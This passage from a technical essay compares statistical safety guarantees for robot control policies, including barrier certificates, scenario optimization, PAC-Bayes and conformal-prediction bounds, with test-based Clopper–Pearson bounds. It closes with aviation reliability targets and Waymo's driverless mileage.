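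Track records are a better source. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a flaw those requirements address, and comparing the answers with service history. That history is ambiguous, since a product can run for years without failing and still contain faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, therefore derive cautious values from the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. A robotics group could keep the same kind of record for its certified policies, noting how often field data later contradicted a proof's assumptions. The record would have to be fairly long, because even nine policies without a contradiction give, under a uniform prior, a probability of only 10/11, or 0.91, that the assumptions hold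 for the tenth.

Where several values remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend a sensitivity analysis. For the proved bound of $10^{-6}$ it looks like this:

| $q$ | Worst-case mean before testing | Worst-case mean after 500 clean rollouts | Worst-case confidence that $p \le 10^{-5}$ after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.501 |
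| 0.9 | 0.1 | $8.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $8.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.999 |

The reply to the objection is fairly strong for the mean. Two assessors who disagree about whether $q$ is 0.5 or 0.9 can still agree, after 500 clean rollouts, that the chance of a violation in the next one is below one in 1,000. But the last column repeats the assessor's own $q$ almost exactly. Until there are tens of thousands of clean rollouts, a claim that $p$ is below $10^{-5}$ has no more support than the judgement that the proof applies.

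## Guarantees that are theorems but need sampled data

A barrier certificate requires a complete model of the system, including its noise, and the bound it proves has no confidence level. Engineers seldom have such a model, but they often have recorded disturbances, a simulator or a set of training environments. Several theorems use samples from these sources to derive an upper bound on the failure probability. Papers tend to call these bounds theoretical guarantees, but they hold only with a stated confidence, as test-based bounds do, because an unlucky sample can make them wrong. Their main advantage is that some of them let an engineer use the same samples to design a policy and bound its risk. Doing this with a Clopper–Pearson bound requires a correction for every policy the engineer might have chosen.

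### Designing a controller on sampled scenarios

Suppose an engineer sets the top speed of a delivery robot using recordings of $N$ patches of slippery floor. The robot can cross each patch safely up to some speed, and the engineer chooses the highest speed that is safe on all of them. Let $s$ be the speed at which a share $\varepsilon$ of all patches would cause a violation. The chosen speed exceeds $s$ only if every recorded patch is safe at $s$, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, which is 0.30% for 1,000 patches. $N$ violation-free rollouts of a fixed policy give the same bound, so using the recordings to choose the speed does not loosen the bound here.

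Scenario optimization extends this idea to $d$ decision variables. The engineer minimizes a convex cost subject to one convex constraint for each of $N$ sampled scenarios. Let $V$ be the probability that a new scenario breaks its constraint at the solution. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, build on the standard theorem, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti published in 2008:

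$$\Pr[V > \varepsilon] \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

This is the sum behind the Clopper–Pearson bound for $d-1$ violations in $N$ rollouts. Each decision variable after the first therefore costs as much as one observed violation. With 1,000 scenarios and 95% confidence:

| Decision variables | Scenario bound | Fresh violation-free rollouts that give the same bound |
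|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.47% | about 630 |
| 10 | 1.6% | about 190 |
| 100 | 11.6% | about 25 |
| 900 | 91% | 2 |

With ten variables, an engineer would need about 5,200 scenarios to match the 0.3% bound that 1,000 fresh tests without a violation give. The last row has as many variables as a small neural controller has weights, but the theorem would not apply to such a controller because the constraints are not convex in a network's weights. Scenario optimization suits controllers and certificates with only a few adjustable numbers.

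The formula assumes that the solution rests on as many as $d$ scenarios, and it often rests on fewer. A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the solution. Shang and You count these constraints after solving the problem, then run validation tests on fresh scenarios and combine both counts in one bound. Their example is a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, with 18 decision variables and model coefficients that vary by 10%. They designed it on 500 sampled aircraft and validated it on another 500. In one run the solution had three support constraints, and two of the validation aircraft broke the design condition. At 99.9999% confidence the bounds were:

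| Evidence | Bound |
|---|---|
| Number of variables only | 8.89% |
| Three support constraints | 4.86% |
| Two violations in 500 validation tests | 3.76% |
| Support constraints and validation tests | 2.68% |

If the engineer had known beforehand that the problem could have at most three support constraints, the scenario bound would also have been 3.76%. It rises to 4.86% because the engineer learned the number of support constraints from the design data.

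In this example, a violation means that an aircraft does not satisfy a matrix inequality that guarantees quick settling. An aircraft that violates the inequality may still settle quickly, so the bound is looser for slow settling than for violations.

Combining the two counts helps most when validation tests are scarce. Shang and You repeated the exercise 2,000 times and measured how far each bound lay above the true violation probability. With 500 design scenarios and 100 validation tests, the bound from the tests alone exceeded it by an average of 14.0 percentage points, and the combined bound by 3.4. With 1,000 validation tests, the averages were 2.2 and 1.7. The guarantee covers one design followed by one validation, and Shang and You warn that it no longer holds if a designer repeats the validation until the result looks good.

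### Training environments as evidence

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", do not need convexity and so can cover neural networks. The engineer chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies before seeing the training data. Training produces a second distribution $Q$, and the engineer deploys a policy drawn from it at random. By custom, $P$ is the "prior" and $Q$ the "posterior", although Bayes' theorem need not connect them. The bound depends on how far training has moved $Q$ away from $P$, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

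$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If $P$ gives equal weight to $K$ policies and training selects one of them, the divergence is $\ln K$. A divergence of 20 thus corresponds to picking one policy out of about 485 million.

A widely used form of the bound, due to Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer, covers the failure probability $r$ in a new environment, averaged over policies drawn from $Q$. If those policies have no failures in $N$ independent training environments, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

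$$r \le 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 20 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 7.1. The numerator is then 27.1 and the bound is 2.7%.

For comparison, a Bonferroni correction over 485 million candidate policies, one of which passes 1,000 tests without a violation, gives a bound of 2.3%. PAC-Bayes makes a similar correction for a continuous range of policies, and allots more of the error allowance to policies that $P$ weights more heavily.

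PAC-Bayes uses all 1,000 environments both to train the policy and to compute the bound. An engineer could instead train on 889 environments and hold out the other 111. If the policy passed all 111, the ordinary test bound would also be 2.7%. PAC-Bayes is therefore worthwhile mainly when data are so scarce that holding out a ninth of them would noticeably harm the policy, or when the divergence is much smaller than 20.

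Small divergences are hard to achieve with neural networks. If a controller has 900 weights, and $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussian with the same spread in every weight, a divergence of 20 allows each weight to move by only about 0.21 standard deviations. If training also halves the spread of every weight, the divergence rises by 286 and the bound rises from 2.7% to 27%.

In December 2025, Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, applied such bounds to neural controllers of about this size. Two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or an obstacle. The team had 32 recorded disturbances, here random shifts in the starting state, and compared ordinary training with training that minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound. These are average results over five random seeds for one of the two network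 types:

| Training method | Collisions per 100 test rollouts | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.64 | 70 min |
| PAC-Bayes, one candidate controller | 0.91 | 77 min |
| PAC-Bayes, five candidate controllers | 0.65 | 375 min |
| PAC-Bayes, learned continuous distribution | 0.75 | 104 min |

The ordinary controllers had no collisions on their training data, so they had overfitted. The results for the other network type were similar, although the collision rate after ordinary training varied widely between seeds.

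These collision rates are measurements on 500 test rollouts, and the theorem does not bound them. It bounds the expected value of a cost that mixes distance from the target, control effort and penalties for near-collisions, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. For a single sampled controller $\theta$, with true cost $L$ and average cost $\hat L$ over $S$ recorded disturbances, the bound is

$$L \le \hat L + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)+\frac{\lambda}{8S},$$

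where the designer fixes $\lambda$ in advance. Applied to the case of 1,000 environments above, with the best possible $\lambda$, this formula gives 10.7% instead of 2.7%. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it takes no advantage of the small variance of rare events.

With 32 disturbances and 90% confidence, the $\lambda$ that Boroujeni and colleagues chose keeps the bound above 0.19 however good the prior is, while the measured test costs were below 0.1. In practice, the bound applied directly was above 1, and therefore vacuous, for up to 128 recorded disturbances. They got it below 1 by using part of the data to learn a better prior and the rest to compute the bound. They added this step after *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and it gives up some of the benefit of not having to split the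 data.

So the experiment is good evidence that the PAC-Bayes objective prevents overfitting, but it provides no useful limit on the probability of a collision. The same theorem would bound $p$ if the cost were 1 for rollouts with a collision and 0 for all others, but gradient-based training could not learn directly from such a cost.

### Conformal prediction and a disputed use of it

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. The user defines a score that is high for outcomes that fit the model badly, and computes it for $N$ calibration samples. The prediction set includes an outcome if more than $J$ calibration samples score at least as high.

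The basic guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as over new outcomes. Vladimir Vovk proved a "training-conditional" version in 2012 that treats the two separately. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration samples, the prediction set contains a new outcome with probability at least $1-E$, where

$$\delta = \sum_{j=0}^{J}\binom{N}{j}E^j(1-E)^{N-j}.$$

The same binomial sum appears when the theorem is applied to safety tests. Lin and Bansal (2023) did this in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* for a neural network that learns which starting states let a controller avoid a collision. They drew random states from the region the network classified as safe, simulated a rollout from each, and counted the violations. For three cars with a nine-dimensional joint state, they found 731 violations in 3,684,118 rollouts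 and concluded with 90% confidence that at most 0.021% of the region is unsafe.

Their earlier method could certify only regions with no observed violations. Allowing some violations increased the certified volume by about 45% in the three-car example, but also raised the limit on the unsafe share from 0.001% to 0.026%.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) objects that this use of conformal prediction gives no valid safety guarantee. The paper directs this objection at work by Lin and Bansal, a later paper on black-box systems that Bansal co-wrote, and work by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager on simulated robot rollouts.

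Their example has two calibration samples. Each is unsafe with unknown probability $b$, an unsafe outcome scores 1 and a safe one 0, and $J$ is 1. The theorem then holds with confidence $E^2$. Let $E$ be 0.9, for a confidence of 81%, and suppose that $b$ is really 0.95:

| Calibration samples | Probability | Prediction set | Chance that it contains the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 0.9025 | Safe or unsafe | 1 |
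| At least one safe | 0.0975 | Safe | 0.05 |

The theorem guarantees that, in at least 81% of cases, the prediction set has at least a 10% chance of containing the next outcome. The procedure achieves this in 90% of cases, but only by predicting that the next outcome will be either safe or unsafe. A tester who sees one safe and one unsafe sample might infer with 81% confidence that $b$ is at most 0.9. This inference is false here, and Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem cannot provide a confidence bound on $b$. They recommend standard methods such as Clopper–Pearson.

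The example does not support such a strong conclusion, because Clopper–Pearson gives the same answer. After one violation in two rollouts, its 81% upper bound solves $1-u^2 = 0.19$, so $u = 0.9$. This bound is also wrong if $b$ is 0.95. A valid 81% procedure may err in up to 19% of test campaigns, and with $b = 0.95$ Clopper–Pearson errs in the same 9.75% of them as the conformal method. The prediction "safe or unsafe" corresponds to an upper bound of 1, which is always true but uninformative. A tester therefore has a valid confidence bound if they fix $J$ and $E$ beforehand, then report $E$ after at most $J$ violations and 1 otherwise.

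Coppola and Mazo are more convincing when they point out that the theorem requires settings fixed in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal choose theirs after counting the violations. The theorem alone does not justify this, but Clopper and Pearson's argument does, and it gives the same binomial sum. The 0.021% figure is therefore still valid, although conformal prediction adds nothing to its justification.

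Lin and Bansal write that the safe share of the region follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$, where $k$ is the observed number of violations. This makes sense only as a Bayesian posterior, under the improper prior that reproduces the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, but conformal prediction does not supply a prior.

They also give $(N-k)/(N+1)$ as a lower limit on the probability of safety, which is equivalent to an upper limit of $(k+1)/(N+1)$ on $p$. If $p$ is 2% and each test has 100 rollouts, this upper limit is too low in the 40% of tests that have zero or one violation.

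The objection also applies to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, November 2025). In its simulation, a car must overtake another while a third approaches from the front. A simple driving policy collided or left the road in 46% of trials, so a learned safety filter takes over when it predicts danger. The five trained filters had violation rates from 2% to 22%. An ensemble that follows the filter with the highest confidence of safety had two violations in 50 trials.

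To certify the resulting policy, Tabbara and colleagues set the conformal error level to $(k+1)/(N+1)$ from the observed violation count $k$, as Lin and Bansal do. They score each rollout by its smallest safety margin instead of pass or fail, but this does not help, because the safety claim depends only on whether the margin is positive. For two violations in 50 rollouts, their averaged formula would limit $p$ to 5.9%, while the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is 12.1%. The upper end of their Beta distribution also gives 12.1%, so a bound taken from there is sound.

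### Guarantees for tasks the policy has not met

A policy that handles many tasks may meet one in use that nobody tested. If the tester draws the test tasks at random from the distribution that the policy will face, the results can also be used to draw conclusions about new tasks. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that, with stated confidence, the policy meets a user-chosen performance threshold on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all tasks. The guarantee must allow for the error from observing only some of the tasks and the error from estimating performance on each with a limited number of rollouts.

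In the paper's illustrative example, an agent crosses a small grid in five steps and may slip at each one, with a slip probability that differs from task to task. The experiment samples 250 tasks, runs 1,000 rollouts on each, and certifies the policy at 99% confidence for every threshold. Because the true distribution is known, the certified share of tasks can be compared with the true share, and it lies slightly below it.

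Suppose none of the 250,000 rollouts has a violation, and we divide the 1% error allowance equally between rollouts and tasks. Each of the 250 tasks gets 0.5% divided by 250, or 0.002%, which gives an upper bound of 1.1% on its failure probability. Using the remaining 0.5%, we can conclude that at most 2.1% of all tasks exceed that bound. The failure probability for one rollout of a new task is then at most the sum of the two bounds, about 3.2%.

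One violation-free rollout on each of the 250 tasks would limit that probability to 1.8%, also at 99% confidence. Each pair of a random task and a random rollout is one independent trial, so Clopper–Pearson applies to the 250 pairs. The other 249,750 rollouts are useful for a different claim, that few tasks are dangerous. That claim matters to someone who will use the policy on one task all year.

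Counting the 250,000 rollouts as independent trials would wrongly give a limit of 0.002%. If the policy always failed on 1% of tasks, a sample of 250 tasks would include none of those tasks 8% of the time. The test would then have no violations, even though the true failure probability would be at least 1%.

### Proofs with an estimated disturbance distribution

An engineer may know a robot's equations of motion well and its disturbances poorly. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, compute barrier certificates for this situation from a finite set of recorded disturbances. One of their methods looks for a function $h$ that is positive only at safe states and satisfies

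$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k)$$

at every safe state and for every recorded disturbance, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If a new disturbance also satisfies the condition, a system that starts the step with positive $h$ ends it with positive $h$ and stays safe. Statistical learning theory then limits the chance that a new disturbance breaks the condition. The disturbances must be bounded, independent and identically distributed, but their distribution can otherwise have any shape.

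When $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed terms, the search for the weights is a convex scenario problem. With ten weights and 1,000 recorded disturbances, the scenario bound is 1.6% per step at 95% confidence, which becomes 55% over 50 steps. Reducing the 50-step bound to 2% would take about 39,000 disturbances, or 780 rollouts' worth. A direct test needs only 149 violation-free rollouts for the same bound, but it covers only the average over the starting states sampled, whereas the certificate covers every starting state where $h$ is positive.

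Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers on sampled barrier certificates apply Chebyshev's inequality, which is valid for a function chosen in advance, to a function chosen using the data. They say this step needs further justification. Their own theorems use bounds that hold for all candidate functions at once.

Assuming a shape for the distribution greatly reduces the amount of data needed. For the earlier one-dimensional system $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, the certificate $x^6$ proves a bound of 0.017 over 50 steps when the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If the engineer knows the noise is Gaussian with mean zero but has to estimate the standard deviation, and 100 recordings give an estimate of 0.1, a standard confidence bound limits the true value to 0.113 at 95% confidence. A larger standard deviation always increases the certificate's expected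 rise, so a proof for 0.113 also covers every smaller value. That proof gives a bound of 0.019.

This result has two error probabilities. The recordings mislead the engineer with probability at most $\delta$, and if they do not, a rollout contains a violation with probability at most $b$. The chance that one set of recordings followed by one rollout ends in a violation is therefore at most $\delta + b$. For the same 100 recordings:

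| Confidence | Limit on the standard deviation | Proved bound $b$ | $\delta + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.113 | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| 99% | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 99.9% | 0.127 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Most of the total in the first row comes from $\delta$, so requiring higher confidence lowers the total even though $b$ rises slightly. If the engineer also checks the certificate at randomly sampled states, that check has its own error probability, which adds to $\delta$.

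The sum $\delta + b$ describes a single rollout, so a fleet operator who relies on it may misjudge the fleet's risk. A thousand robots that rely on the same recordings have separate chances of a violation in each rollout, but they share the risk that the recordings were unrepresentative. Unrepresentative recordings may make the proved bound too low for every robot at once.

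## When the proved bound is tighter and when testing is

An engineer with a proved bound $b$ may want to know how much testing would support the same limit. After $n$ violation-free rollouts, the Clopper–Pearson bound is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the error allowance. Setting this equal to $b$ and solving for $n$ gives the break-even number

$$n^* = \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-b)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{b},$$

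which is about $3/b$ at 95% confidence. With fewer clean rollouts the proved bound is lower, and with more the test-based bound is lower. Rounded up to whole rollouts:

| Proved bound | Break-even number at 95% | Break-even number at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

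Testing can match a proved bound of a few percent in seconds in a simulator, or in a few days on a real robot. Badings and colleagues proved a bound of one in a million for several small control problems. To match that at one minute per rollout, a single robot would need 5.7 years of continuous testing without a violation.

At the break-even number of rollouts, the two bounds are equal, but the proved bound is more certain. If its assumptions hold, the proved bound is always correct, whereas a test-based bound can still be wrong in up to 5% of test campaigns. Reducing this error rate, $\alpha$, by a factor of ten takes about $2.3/b$ more rollouts, and no finite number of rollouts reduces it to zero.

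The break-even number $n^*$ also assumes that no rollout in the test contains a violation. If the true failure probability is $p$, all $n^*$ rollouts pass with probability about $\alpha^{p/b}$. At 95% confidence, that is 97% when $p$ is a hundredth of $b$, 74% when it is a tenth and only 22% when it is half. A cautious tester therefore plans more rollouts. Matching a proved bound of 2% takes 236 rollouts if one contains a violation and 313 if two do.

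### How close the proof is to the truth

Suppose that the proof and the test limit exactly the same failure probability, and that the proof is valid but loose, so that $b$ is above $p$. As the test grows, the observed violation rate settles at $p$ and the margin above it shrinks towards zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound therefore falls below $b$ eventually, however good the proof is. When the test contains many violations, the number of rollouts this takes at 95% confidence is roughly

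$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(b-p)^2}.$$

For a policy that fails in 1% of rollouts, a typical test needs about 550 rollouts to give a tighter bound than a proved 2%, about 30,000 for 1.1%, and about 2.7 million for 1.01%. The formula gives only 268 in the first case because it underestimates the number needed when there are few violations. If the proved bound $b$ equaled the true failure rate $p$, a test of any fixed size would give a bound below $b$ at most 5% of the time, and that bound would be wrong because it would also be below $p$.

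Certificates seldom give bounds close to the true failure probability. For the one-dimensional system $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, the certificate $x^6$ proves a bound of 0.017, while the true failure probability is below one in a trillion. A tester can get a tighter bound with 175 rollouts, which will almost certainly all be free of violations. An engineer could also tighten the proved bound by searching for a better certificate, so which bound is tighter depends partly on whether more computing time goes into the proof or the test.

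### When the proof covers the worst start

The argument fails if the proof covers every starting state and the tester draws starting states at random, because the test bounds only the average failure probability. Even infinitely many trials would not bound the failure probability at the worst starting state, because a single state has no weight in the average.

A tester who knows which start is worst can begin every rollout there, and the break-even number applies again. In the one-dimensional example, the worst starts are the two ends of the starting interval. For most policies nobody knows the worst start, so the tester has to cover the whole starting region.

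The point in the square, from Mazouz and colleagues, gives an idea of the cost. Their controller applies one fixed action in each cell of a grid. If its 100 cells form a ten-by-ten grid, the whole starting square lies in one cell. Two starts a distance $d$ apart then lead to next positions that are $1.05d$ apart on average, with the same Gaussian noise around each. The failure probabilities of the two starts can therefore differ by at most

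$$\frac{1.05\,d}{0.1\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 4.2\,d.$$

With a 30-by-30 grid of test starts, every point in the starting square is within 0.0024 of a tested start, so its violation probability can exceed that start's by at most 0.01. To match the proved worst-case bound of 2%, the tester therefore needs a bound of 1% at each of the 900 test starts. With a Bonferroni correction, this requires 975 rollouts without a violation from each start, or about 880,000 in total. Bounding the average violation probability at 2% requires only 149 such rollouts.

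The calculation also uses the equation of motion and the noise distribution, so it loses the main advantage of testing, which is not needing a model. And the array grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as do the grids used in many proofs.

### Four certificates and 500 simulated runs

Mazouz and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each of four tasks, so their results allow a direct comparison. Besides the point in the square, with and without an obstacle, they controlled the temperature of three rooms and steered a wheeled robot with a four-dimensional state, known as a unicycle. At 95% confidence the bounds are:

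| Task | Proved bound, worst start | Violations in 500 runs | Clopper–Pearson, average start | Hoeffding, average start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the square | 2.0% | 0 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Point with obstacle | 4.1% | 6 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Three rooms | 5.4% | 0 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Unicycle | 5.0% | 0 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

A three-room run that stayed safe for its full 100 steps was also safe for the 50 that the proof covers.

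The Clopper–Pearson bound from the test is tighter than the proved bound in every row. The Hoeffding bound from the test is looser than the proved bound in every row, although the difference for the three rooms is within the rounding of the published constants. The policy, proof and data are the same in both comparisons, so the ranking depends on the method of computing the test bound. But Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than Clopper–Pearson's, so the comparison with Hoeffding gives no reason to prefer the proof.

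With Hoeffding's inequality, the break-even number of clean rollouts is $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2b^2)$. Matching a proved bound of 5% takes 600 rollouts instead of 59, so the unicycle test fell 100 short. Matching a bound of 2% takes 3,745 instead of 149, and matching one in a million takes 1.5 trillion.

The Clopper–Pearson figures give no upper bound on the risk at the worst start, but they do give a lower bound, because the worst start is at least as risky as the average. In the obstacle task, six violations in 500 runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 0.5% on the average failure probability. Together with the proved upper bound, this puts the failure probability at the worst start between about 0.5% and 4.1%. A better certificate could lower the proved bound only as far as the true value in that range.

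The proofs themselves vary widely with computing effort. These are the bounds for different numbers of grid cells:

| Task | Cells | Computing time | Proved bound | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the square | 81 | 0.9 s | 30% | 9 |
| Point in the square | 100 | 2.4 s | 2.0% | 149 |
| Point in the square | 400 | 20 s | 1.9% | 157 |
| Unicycle | 1,800 | 46 min | 18% | 16 |
| Unicycle | 2,400 | 66 min | 5% | 59 |

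For the unicycle with 1,800 cells, the published $\beta$ of 0.0220 would make the bound vacuous. The reported safety probability of 82% fits 0.0022, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Each grid also produces a new controller, so part of the improvement may come from safer control rather than a tighter proof. For the point in the square, adding 19 cells and 1.5 seconds of computing raised the number of rollouts needed to match the proved bound by 140, while the next 300 cells raised it by only eight.

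### Long rollouts

Each control step of the unicycle lasts a hundredth of a second, so the 5% bound covers half a second of driving. Its certificate has $\eta = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.0006$, and the same certificate gives these bounds over longer periods:

| Horizon | Proved bound | Break-even number | Total driving in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5% | 59 | 30 s |
| 1 s | 8% | 36 | 36 s |
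| 5 s | 32% | 8 | 40 s |
| 10 s | 62% | 4 | 40 s |

The total in the last column hardly changes. Matching the certificate takes about $3/b$ rollouts of $N$ steps without a violation, or $3N/(\eta+\beta N)$ steps in all, which is always less than $3/\beta$. For the unicycle, $3/\beta$ is 5,000 steps, so under a minute of violation-free driving, divided into rollouts as long as the horizon, is enough at any horizon. But the true failure probability also rises with the horizon, and a policy that drifts slowly towards danger might not stay safe for ten seconds.

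A longer task favours the proof if the certificate's bound does not grow with time, as with the reach-avoid supermartingales that Badings and colleagues used. This is because the break-even number of rollouts stays the same while each rollout takes longer.

### One failure in a billion hours

Testing becomes impractical for very small probabilities. The best-known target comes from aviation, where a civil airliner should have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

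If we treat each flight hour as a rollout, the break-even number is three billion hours. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take 342,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 aircraft would take 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor starts with no useful knowledge of it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

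$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a billion. It would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of surviving a billion more. An assessor can shorten the test only by starting with strong beliefs. In one example, an assessor who wants even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must already believe the odds are nearly even before testing.

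In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* using a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission, a target ten times stricter per hour. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 systems. Even then, one failure would not be enough for a reliable estimate.

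Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could test and repair a program, then extrapolate from the results. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the data and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and that finding the last one alone would take some 340,000 years. The trend also assumes that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can add a new fault, with no limit on the harm. The same is true of retraining a neural policy.

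Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. According to Butler and Finelli, a system that handles one input a day and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing to show its first failure at the target rate. But flight controllers handle at least ten inputs a second, and a policy that steers a robot works at a similar pace.

Computers have since become much faster. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, on 1,000 processors, could cover three billion flight hours in 125 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their argument and accept that cheap computing has eased the limit on test length. They think the main doubts now concern the simulated environment and the program that decides whether each run was a failure. They also reject the fixed numerical limits,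 such as $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand, that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its assessors can afford.

Aviation regulators left the problem of measuring software to $10^{-9}$ unsolved. The target excluded software faults, and the industry's software guideline, DO-178, prescribed good development practice instead of a numerical requirement because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimation. Littlewood and Strigini object that software still needs a very low failure probability, but the evidence used for certification is too weak to establish it.

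In this range, proving a bound takes less effort than testing, since Badings and colleagues needed no more computing time to prove a bound of one in a million than one in five on their simplest problem. The credibility of a proved bound of $10^{-9}$ depends on the model behind it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself.

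### Driverless miles

Fatal car crashes are common in total but rare per mile. The human rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles is also the benchmark in the 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, for the research organisation RAND. They use the break-even formula with a mile as the unit of testing, which gives these distances at 95% confidence:

| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it |
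|---|---|---|
| Fatalities | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance. A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, which increase the distance required. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers must drive 8.8 billion miles, and record about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. If a vehicle's true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, the formula for closing the gap, with the human rate in place of $b$, gives about 5 billion miles before a test would typically show that the vehicle is safer at all.

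They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate that driverless cars were safe with respect to fatalities before the public began using them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might not be possible to measure their safety accurately until very many of them were on the road.

The miles have come from public use. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million, according to *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026), an item on the Chinese car-news site 新浪汽车.

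The June total is very close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. If there had been no deaths in those miles, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. But the record includes serious crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts, a 95% reduction, which implies three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

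For this combined category, three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the benchmark rate of 0.21, so counting crashes is enough to show a rate below the benchmark. The comparison depends on the benchmark, which Waymo builds from police reports and adjusts for the streets where its cars drive most.

There is no such answer for deaths alone. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French report from September 2026, notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The upper bound on fatal crashes would be 1.7 per 100 million miles if one of the three serious crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. The human figure of 1.09 is only a rough standard, because it counts deaths instead of crashes and includes motorways, which the Waymo benchmark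 leaves out.

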